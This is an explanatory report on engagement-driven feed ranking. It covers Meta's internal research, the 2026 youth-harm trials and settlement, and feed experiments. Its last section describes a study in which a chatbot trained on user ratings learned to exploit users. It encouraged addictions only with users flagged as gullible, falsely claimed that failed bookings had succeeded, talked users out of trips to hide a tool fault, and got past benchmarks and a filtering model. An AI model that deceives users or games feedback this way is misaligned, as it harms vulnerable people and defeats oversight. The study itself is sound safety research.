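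The weight on reactions caused a separate problem. The Washington Post reported from the same documents that, from 2017, Facebook counted an angry reaction as five likes, so a 6 per cent chance of an angry reaction raised a post's score as much as a 30 per cent chance of a like. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its staff then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were as active as before.

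### Fixes that staff tested

Removing the points for anger did not measurably reduce engagement on Facebook, but other fixes did. In 2020, The New York Times reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to predict their answers. Ranking lower the posts that the model predicted people would call bad improved feeds by that measure, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version that left more of those posts in the feed. It did not reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it. In effect, Facebook used the number of visits as a guardrail metric and rejected the stronger version, even though users' own answers supported it.

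Another proposal was to remove the part of the formula that predicted how much further discussion a shared post would set off among other people. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health in 2020, after staff found that it reduced misinformation. According to a colleague's notes of a meeting about extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg did not want to launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", which by then was the name of an engagement measure.

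Engagement does not explain every decision. Instagram tested hiding like counts because teenagers had said the counts made them anxious. Staff saw no change in overall well-being, and in 2021 Instagram let users choose whether to hide the counts.

Facebook ran many of these trials as A/B tests, so they are good evidence of how changing a ranking weight affects what people see, but much weaker evidence of how it affects society. In response to the Journal, a Meta spokesman said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

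### Teenagers and the heaviest users

Lawsuits have since made public more documents about young users, mostly Meta's. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court quotes a researcher's slide from June 2023, which stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". A presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer visits, and fewer visits to less time spent. It also described teenagers as very vulnerable to novelty and reward because the part of the brain that restrains impulses is still immature.

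Managers also set targets for engagement. Instagram set a goal of 40 minutes a day per user in 2023 and planned to raise it to 46 by 2026, according to court filings cited in Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*. A few heavy users can raise such an average. Meta's records show that the top 1 per cent of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. In August 2022, Meta's staff reported that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used it at hours when most people would be asleep.

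Some of the worst results came from recommending people instead of posts. Software that predicts whom a user will engage with will suggest children to an adult who seeks them out, unless something prevents it, because its objective leaves out children's safety. In June 2019, Meta's staff found that 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to suspected groomers belonged to teenagers.

### Survey answers and causal evidence

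The best-known finding in the Facebook Files comes from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The finding is based on girls' own answers to surveys. In a presentation from March 2020, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Hindustan Times reported that among teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

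Meta answered in 2021 that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had said they had body-image problems. It added that on 11 of the survey's 12 issues, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both sides relied on teenagers' own explanations of their feelings. A girl can report feeling worse or better, but she cannot know how she would have felt that month without the app.

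Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents by Meta and the University of Chicago, found that time limits and parental supervision had little measurable effect on compulsive use, and that teenagers who had been through bullying or family instability were especially vulnerable. This may mean that engagement features most affect children who already have trouble elsewhere. But the survey has the same limit, because children in trouble may also use their phones more for comfort.

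Meta came closer to causal evidence in 2020 with a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants then reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to plaintiffs' filings made public in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried the results, while Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, so those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. The study also compared using Facebook with not using it, so it could not separate the effect of the ranking from that of everything else on the site. Independent researchers have since run randomised tests of the ranking itself.

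In the New Mexico case, the health scientist Zachary Ward estimated that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that would not exist without social media. That is 21 per cent of the children who have any mental health concern, which implies that nearly half of the age group has one. He used medical literature and a 2023 school survey, adjusting for other causes the survey recorded. His estimate covers every social media company, and could be too high if unhappiness leads children to use social media more, or if the survey missed other causes of both social media use and mental health concerns. The judge accepted that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. The judge also noted that 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube daily in 2024, compared with 50 per cent for Instagram and 20 per cent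 for Facebook.

### The trials of 2026

Four American cases tested these claims in 2026.

| Case | Outcome | Amount | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, one young woman against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict, 25 March | $6 million | Trial judge refused to overturn it in June, and Meta appealed in July |
| New Mexico, consumer protection | Jury verdict, 24 March | $375 million | Meta has said it will appeal |
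| New Mexico, public nuisance | Judge's ruling, 6 August | $567 million | Meta has said it will appeal |
| State attorneys general, federal court in Oakland | Settlement, 26 August | Up to about $17 billion | First changes to teenagers' accounts due this month |

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, Kaley, aged 20, said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She blamed them for addictive use, depression, distress about her appearance and suicidal thoughts. A majority of jurors found that both companies were negligent in designing and operating their products and had failed to warn users, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jury held Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent. Half of the $6 million was punitive, because jurors found "malice, oppression or fraud". The verdict covers the design as a whole, so it does not establish how much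 of the harm came from the ranking.

The companies blamed Kaley's family history, learning disabilities and troubles at home and school, and argued that she had used the apps to cope. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that the verdict misrepresented YouTube, which it calls a streaming platform, not a social media site. A former therapist had testified that activity on social media could "make or break her mood", though Meta pointed out that no therapist had named social media as the cause of her problems.

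On 9 June, the judge rejected Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Its share of the damages is $4.2 million, about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue, but thousands of similar claims are pending. A second Los Angeles trial would have given another indication of what those claims are worth, but it ended without a verdict in November when Snap, the last defendant, settled with the two teenage plaintiffs (CNA, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027 (Cybernews, *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat's addictive features*).

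The $375 million penalty against Meta in New Mexico is for misleading people, so it does not measure how many children Meta harmed. The judge told jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if they had been. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

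In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared Meta to a factory and the harm to children to the factory's pollution. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. For five years, Meta must also limit teenagers' monthly use of Facebook and Instagram, restrict notifications and tighten controls on adults' contact with minors, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Meta said that it works hard to keep people safe and that the state had misrepresented the facts.

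### Design or speech

Biedscheid held that Meta had optimised engagement in ways that harmed teenagers, but he refused to order any change to its recommendation algorithm. He based the refusal on the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from most liability for what their users post.

The plaintiffs in both states had avoided Section 230 by suing over design. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), argues that design and content cannot be separated. He says nobody would become addicted to an Instagram with the same endless scroll and algorithm if every post were a video of paint drying, and concludes that the alleged harm comes from the posts. He quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor, who calls the line between design choices and publishing decisions "illusory". Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta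 With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) also warns that the New Mexico verdict gives authorities a new way to punish platforms for their users' speech.

The paint example shows that a feed needs interesting posts to do harm, but the feed's design may still contribute. Changing how much comments count in the ranking can change what a user sees even when the available posts stay the same. Masnick and Goldman make a stronger argument when they describe ordering posts as an editor's work. If a company can be liable for ranking an angry but lawful argument too high, its safest response is to hide such arguments. Sending a notification at three in the morning is less like editing, and a court can forbid it without restricting any post.

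The *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), written for judges by STRIPED, a Harvard programme, disagrees with Masnick and treats engagement ranking as a product designed to maximise time spent and advertising revenue. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform that curates posts by its own content standards, but it has not decided whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a petition asking the Court to review a Nevada decision, Meta (2026) argues that the protection covers editorial decisions about how to publish content.

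Biedscheid's ruling fell between these positions. He allowed the claim because it concerned Meta's design, but held that changing the algorithm would directly alter how the platform displays content, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reported that he also called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational". He left decisions about endless scroll and autoplay to lawmakers, partly because he thought restricting only one company would drive its users to competitors.

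### What Meta agreed to change

The trial that began in Oakland on 18 August ended in a settlement after eight days, so no jury decided whether Meta had deliberately designed its platforms to addict children. Meta admitted no liability. It agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Even the full amount would cost it less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue each year. Meta also agreed to some of the measures that Biedscheid had declined to order.

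Starting this month, teenagers in most states will be able to choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026) reports that Meta must offer the choice again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns off the reminders, and may not preselect an answer. Parents can lock the setting. But the ranked feed remains the default. Open Canada's *Online Harms Should Not Be Reframed as User Choices* argues that most of the terms restrict how teenagers use the platforms instead of how the platforms work.

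The time limits may have more effect than that objection implies. From 2027, teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift. Once a teenager reaches the limit, a stronger habit can't increase their time on either app that day. Meta therefore has less to gain from changes that mainly increase use among its heaviest young users, even if the ranking formula stays the same. Project MYST's finding about parental controls is less discouraging here because the limit applies without parents doing anything.

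The settlement also bans showing like counts to under-18s, although Instagram's own test found that hiding them did little for well-being.

Dimitri Christakis and colleagues used phone records from 1,803 young Android users to estimate that the two-hour limit would affect 7.7 per cent of them, according to naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną*. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had the same rules, the figure would be 63.1 per cent. The estimate is based on past behaviour, so it does not allow for teenagers who switch apps or get round the limit. Christakis has served as an expert witness in social media cases.

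About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and paying a matching sum (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*). Neither has agreed so far. European regulators have pursued TikTok over similar features under a different law.

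## Experiments that changed what a feed is ranked for

A company that ranks its feed by engagement usually assumes that people spend more time on things they like more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how this assumption can fail even if a platform's only aim is to benefit its users. Independent researchers have since tested other rankings on real feeds, often by asking volunteers to install browser extensions that collect or reorder posts.

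### Why a longer session can be a worse one

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. A considered self decides whether to open the app and, when the impulsive self is not in control, whether to stay. They count only the considered self's wishes as what the user really wants. A critic could object that people sometimes disown pleasures they do enjoy.

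A session then has two parts. At first the user watches items she wants to see. Once she has had enough, she keeps watching only for as long as each item triggers an impulse to see one more. Let v be the average value of a wanted item, W the value of spending the same time elsewhere, q the chance after each item that she still wants more, and p the chance that an item triggers the impulse. On average,

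session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness" and compare it to the pull of potato chips. If v is 1.5 and W is 1, each wanted item brings a net benefit of 0.5 and each unwanted one brings a net loss of 1.

| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
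| Feed that holds her interest longer | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish feed | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five items to seven, so an A/B test that measured session length would score them equally. If the platform makes the feed even more moreish, sessions keep growing until the user watches an average of 2.5 unwanted items. At that point the feed is as engaging as it can be without making her stop opening the app, and her net benefit from using it is zero.

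Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for users. If v = 1.5 + p, the user benefits most from a session of about six items, but the platform could stretch the session to nearly twelve items before the user left.

In the model, users who have little else to do have a low W, so they may put up with more unwanted items. If W is 0.5 instead of 1, the user in the table will tolerate up to 10 unwanted items before leaving, instead of 2.5. The model leaves out habit, so past use does not change what the user wants later.

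Researchers need evidence from outside the session to tell the two kinds of feed apart. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered some smartphone users a tool for limiting their future use and paid others to cut down. People who could set limits used social media substantially less, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted to. The paper fits an economic model to the results and estimates that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Unwanted items make up a similar share of the moreish feed above, 29 per cent, and reduce the user's benefit by four fifths.

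### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) took a more direct approach and asked people what they want. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the top ten tweets in Twitter's engagement ranking for each of 806 American users, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

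The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Tweets in the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). But readers felt happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the ranking seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general.

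Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. They slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking that increased time spent also selected political tweets that users liked less.

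Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

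The simulation did not measure any loss of engagement, because nobody used the new feed. It also used only 20 tweets per person, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A working platform would have to predict most users' answers, as YouTube does. It might also lose visits, as Facebook did when it demoted posts that users would call bad for the world.

### Moving hostile posts down

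In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's engagement ranking but changed the position of hostile political posts. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

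The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The extension changed their feeds only in the last seven days. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In the other, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

After a week, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first. In brief surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when hostile posts moved down and rose by about 5 when there were more of them. These emotional effects had faded by the final survey.

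The first version of the paper reported no statistically significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog's account of that version, however, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. The Decoder's account, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, also reported a slight drop in engagement.

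### Switching the ranking on and off

A chronological feed drops the engagement objective. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the study, 76 per cent of them had used the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning it on and turning it off. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

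Among people who had used the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning the algorithm off did not move political views back. The estimated drop in engagement, 0.06 standard deviations, was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Neither change had a significant effect on well-being or on affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

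Gauthier and colleagues think the political effect lasted because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, including those of conservative activists, which they kept following after it was turned off. But participants had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also have differed in how easily they were influenced. The contrast is weaker for engagement, because the confidence interval for turning the algorithm off includes a fall of up to 0.12.

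If the explanation is right, the chronological option that Meta must offer teenagers will work less well for those who chose which accounts to follow while using the ranked feed. A new user who starts with the chronological feed may benefit more than one who switches after five years.

### Bridging across political groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people in opposed groups both approve of. Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans like one post, while 45 per cent of each group like another. If the two groups are the same size, ranking by average approval puts the first post higher, by 50 per cent to 45. A simple bridging formula could instead score each post by its approval in the less favourable group, which would put the second post higher, by 45 per cent to 10.

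In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this idea on Facebook, Reddit and X. They chose three rankings through a competition and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 American adults. A browser extension applied the rankings to their desktop feeds, except for a control group of 2,729 who saw the normal feeds. The table shows how each ranking changed an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

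| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
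| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. The result supports changing feeds to reduce hostility more than it supports bridging specifically. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the definition of bridging, had no significant effect, and one of the two rankings that had a significant effect only added news. But all five estimates were reductions, and each group may have been too small to show a modest effect.

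On average, the rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier ranking need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. This is reasonable for X, whose existing ranking apparently did not maximise time spent. Facebook's managers might disagree, since losing 22 seconds a day per user across 100 million users comes to more than 600,000 hours a day.

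Across the three sites, participants reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038), mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. The extra time on X therefore does not prove that people liked their new feeds. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that these rankings may have displaced posts users valued. They found no effect on well-being.

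The effects could be larger if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because publishers and politicians would have a reason to write less divisive posts. They could also try to game the ranking, which would be another case of adversarial Goodhart. The trial could not test either possibility, and it did not cover phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the software that scored posts for the two Uprank rankings, helped pay for testing them.

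Two other experiments support more modest claims for alternative rankings. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, researchers changed the ranking on Bluesky, a smaller social network. The new ranking gave users a more accurate picture of social norms without making the site less enjoyable.

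### When better matching raises viewing

Engagement can also rise because a recommender gets better at finding what people like. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the old recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix released.

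The improved system raised total viewing and the share of viewing that came from recommendations. It also shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones. According to the researchers, a recommender defaults to hits when it has too little information about a viewer's taste, while a better one can identify when a viewer would prefer a moderately popular title. This shift would be less expected if the system merely made viewing more habitual.

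But Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix during the project, treat higher viewing as a sign that the new recommendations serve people better. In their model, a user plays a recommended title only if they get more from it than from doing something else. Kleinberg and colleagues reject that assumption, because an impulsive viewer may start another episode at midnight and regret it. The shift in titles makes better matching likely, but it cannot show how much of the extra viewing people were glad about later.

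Netflix's subscribers also pay a fee, so extra viewing raises its revenue less directly than it would on a site that sells advertisements by the view. I would therefore be cautious about applying the result to Instagram.

A recommender's ability to learn from viewers can defeat an attempt to protect them. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. Only randomly chosen users got the boosted videos, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else.

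During the campaign week, total use rose by 2.18 per cent and late-night use by 14.75 per cent, the equivalent of someone who normally watched for 40 minutes after 1 a.m. watching for about 46. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the recommender having underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because of this, it rarely showed them any and collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign put celebrity videos in those users' feeds, and they watched them. The recommender learned from their response and kept showing them related videos after the boost ended.

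Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting an error about users' tastes, and it may well have been. But more viewing at 3 a.m. is a poor sign that users benefited, since the platform had judged that they should be asleep. The recommender's objective still rewarded engagement, so it used their responses to a health message to choose what to show them next. If Luo and colleagues are right about the cause, the platform might have avoided the lasting increase in viewing by keeping those responses out of the recommender's training data.

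### Who the averages leave out

None of these studies' main results separate people who are lonely, depressed or unable to limit their use from everyone else. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, and Gauthier and colleagues divided users by the feed they had started with. The sleep campaign comes closest, because it reached only people who were watching between 1 and 5 a.m., but Luo and colleagues grouped them by their earlier exposure to celebrity videos, not by whether they had trouble stopping.

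The missing comparison matters most for well-being. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an average effect near zero could mean the new feeds changed nobody's well-being, or that they helped a few compulsive users and slightly annoyed many others. The Twitter audit, the reranking trial on X and the Challenge recruited only adults, so they provide no direct evidence about teenagers.

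## A simulated chatbot that learned to single out gullible users

In a simulation, researchers decide which users are vulnerable, so they can make the comparison that the feed experiments lack. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training a large language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies, to earn approval from simulated users. Their paper was the first to report that such a model can learn to behave well with almost everyone but harmfully with the few users who reward harm.

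Developers usually tune chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Companies have good reason to train on users' thumbs-up ratings instead, because these are free and show what customers like. But some users approve of bad advice, so their ratings are only a proxy for how good the advice is.

### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that behaved almost entirely safely in their tests before the new training. They then repeated four steps:

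1. The model talks to simulated users. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. A program labels the top sixteenth of conversations as liked and the bottom sixteenth as disliked, and drops the rest. Out of 160 conversations, it keeps ten of each.
4. Training makes the liked replies more likely and the disliked ones less likely, and the updated model starts the next cycle.

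The fourth step uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. KTO needs only a good or bad label on each reply, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides, while many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message.

Nobody instructed the model to manipulate anyone, and it could come across harmful replies only through random variation in its wording. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training went on.

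### What the model learned in four settings

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit such as gambling, drug use or theft | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking help | A conversation without errors, although the booking tool always failed | To claim that the booking had worked, change the subject or discourage the trip |
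| Advice on actions | A good mood after trying something risky, such as smoking | To play down the risks so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as a loan.

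Users in the booking setting, by contrast, had no special weakness. They could not see the tool's error message, so they liked being told that they had a ticket. A real customer would find out at the airport that there was no ticket, long after giving the thumbs-up.

### Two users in a hundred

Because not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to gamble, Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. Gullible users gave high ratings when the chatbot endorsed their habit, and the others gave high ratings when it told them to stop. The model's input contained only the user's message and some notes from earlier sessions, without the rule that determined the ratings. The notes described gullible users as, for example, overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance.

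Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from the notes and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gullible share fell.

A small change in the description of a user could change the advice from a model trained with 10 per cent gullible users. The researchers tested it with two descriptions of the same man, a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was afraid of falling asleep at work. The model told him to take a small dose when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but praised his three days without the drug and suggested exercise or meditation when the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

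Training favours this policy because it earns higher ratings than treating all users alike. Suppose gullible users rate encouragement 8 and honest advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 7.

| Policy | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 3 | 7 | 6.92 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 8 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Encouraging only with gullible users | 8 | 7 | 7.02 |

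If the model can tell the two groups apart, treating them differently always gives the highest average rating, however small the gullible group is. A seller gains in the same way by charging more to users who can't easily leave. The improvement here is only 0.1 points, but the labelling step can magnify it, because KTO trains only on the eighth of conversations with the most extreme ratings. If every conversation with a gullible user fell into that eighth, 2 per cent of users would supply 16 per cent of the training examples.

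In another test, the model learned to single out gullible users from notes that didn't mention gullibility. There were equal numbers of gullible and other users, and the only clue was a favourite colour, which was red for gullible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to treat users who liked red harmfully. It learned this faster than it had from notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first.

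When the researchers gave gullible users and other users identical openings, the model had to distinguish between them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gullible users and in 20 per cent of the rest. A chatbot that targets people on weak evidence will also harm some who would have preferred honest advice.

Training on paid annotators' ratings is less likely to teach a model to single out gullible people. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

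### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gullible users. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gullible users showed no difference from the original model.

The sycophancy tests consist of quiz questions and requests for feedback on poems and arguments, and the toxicity test consists of sentences for a model to finish. None of them includes notes about a dependent patient, so they do not trigger the harmful behaviour. A test with realistic users would do better, but its average could still hide the harm. If 20 of 1,000 test users are gullible and the model harms all 20, its overall harm rate is 2 per cent, which could be mistaken for occasional error.

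Reading the model's written reasoning did not reliably help either. When the researchers asked it to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although in some entries it wrote openly about influencing or deceiving them. The researchers call these justifications motivated reasoning, and they caution that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

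### Fixes that backfired

The researchers mixed standard safety examples into each training cycle, up to 75 per cent of the training data, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so those scores overstated how much safer the model had become.

The researchers also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. For the filter, they tried a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

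In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about tickets. The model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which also kept the failed tool out of the conversation. In one scratchpad about a trip to Bali, the model planned to suggest other dates or destinations because the user had mentioned being nervous about monkeys at the temples. A customer would eventually discover a false booking, but might never notice that the chatbot had talked them out of a holiday to hide a software fault.

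The filter, GPT-4o-mini, failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking help and advice on actions, it missed much of the subtle steering, even though its booking instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. A plausible explanation is that the best-rated conversations left after filtering were often the closest to what the filter would remove, so each cycle pushed the model further toward that limit.

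The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which training models to be truthful can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

### How far to trust the simulation

The researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable. In the overspending scenario, for instance, they told the model playing a gullible user that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some real people would reward such advice, but it can't show how many would.

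Other details made harmful behavior easier to learn. The booking tool failed every time, and the chatbot's instructions stated that users could not see error messages. In the advice setting, users who took the risky action always enjoyed it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They also relied on GPT-4o-mini to judge most of the harm.

Llama-3-8B is small by current standards. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large. That model is still modest in size, at 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers did not find the slow manipulation that many people fear most. When they tried to optimise ratings over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harm increased little beyond what one or two turns produced. That may reflect a weak training method, so it is poor evidence that long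 conversations are safe.

### Evidence from real users

The simulation depends most on its assumption that some people approve of replies that harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that did not fit their own values. The most common type of severe case, involving distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

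About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, well below the 2 per cent in the simulation, and vulnerable users do not necessarily reward bad advice. The study also observed conversations without training a model on the ratings, so it supports the assumption but does not test whether a model would learn to single out such users.

Meta researchers did train a model on approval from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they used heart-shaped "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot to build a second model that predicts such reactions. They added its prediction to the reward signal for Llama3-70B, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and then ran an A/B test with at least a million messages for each version.

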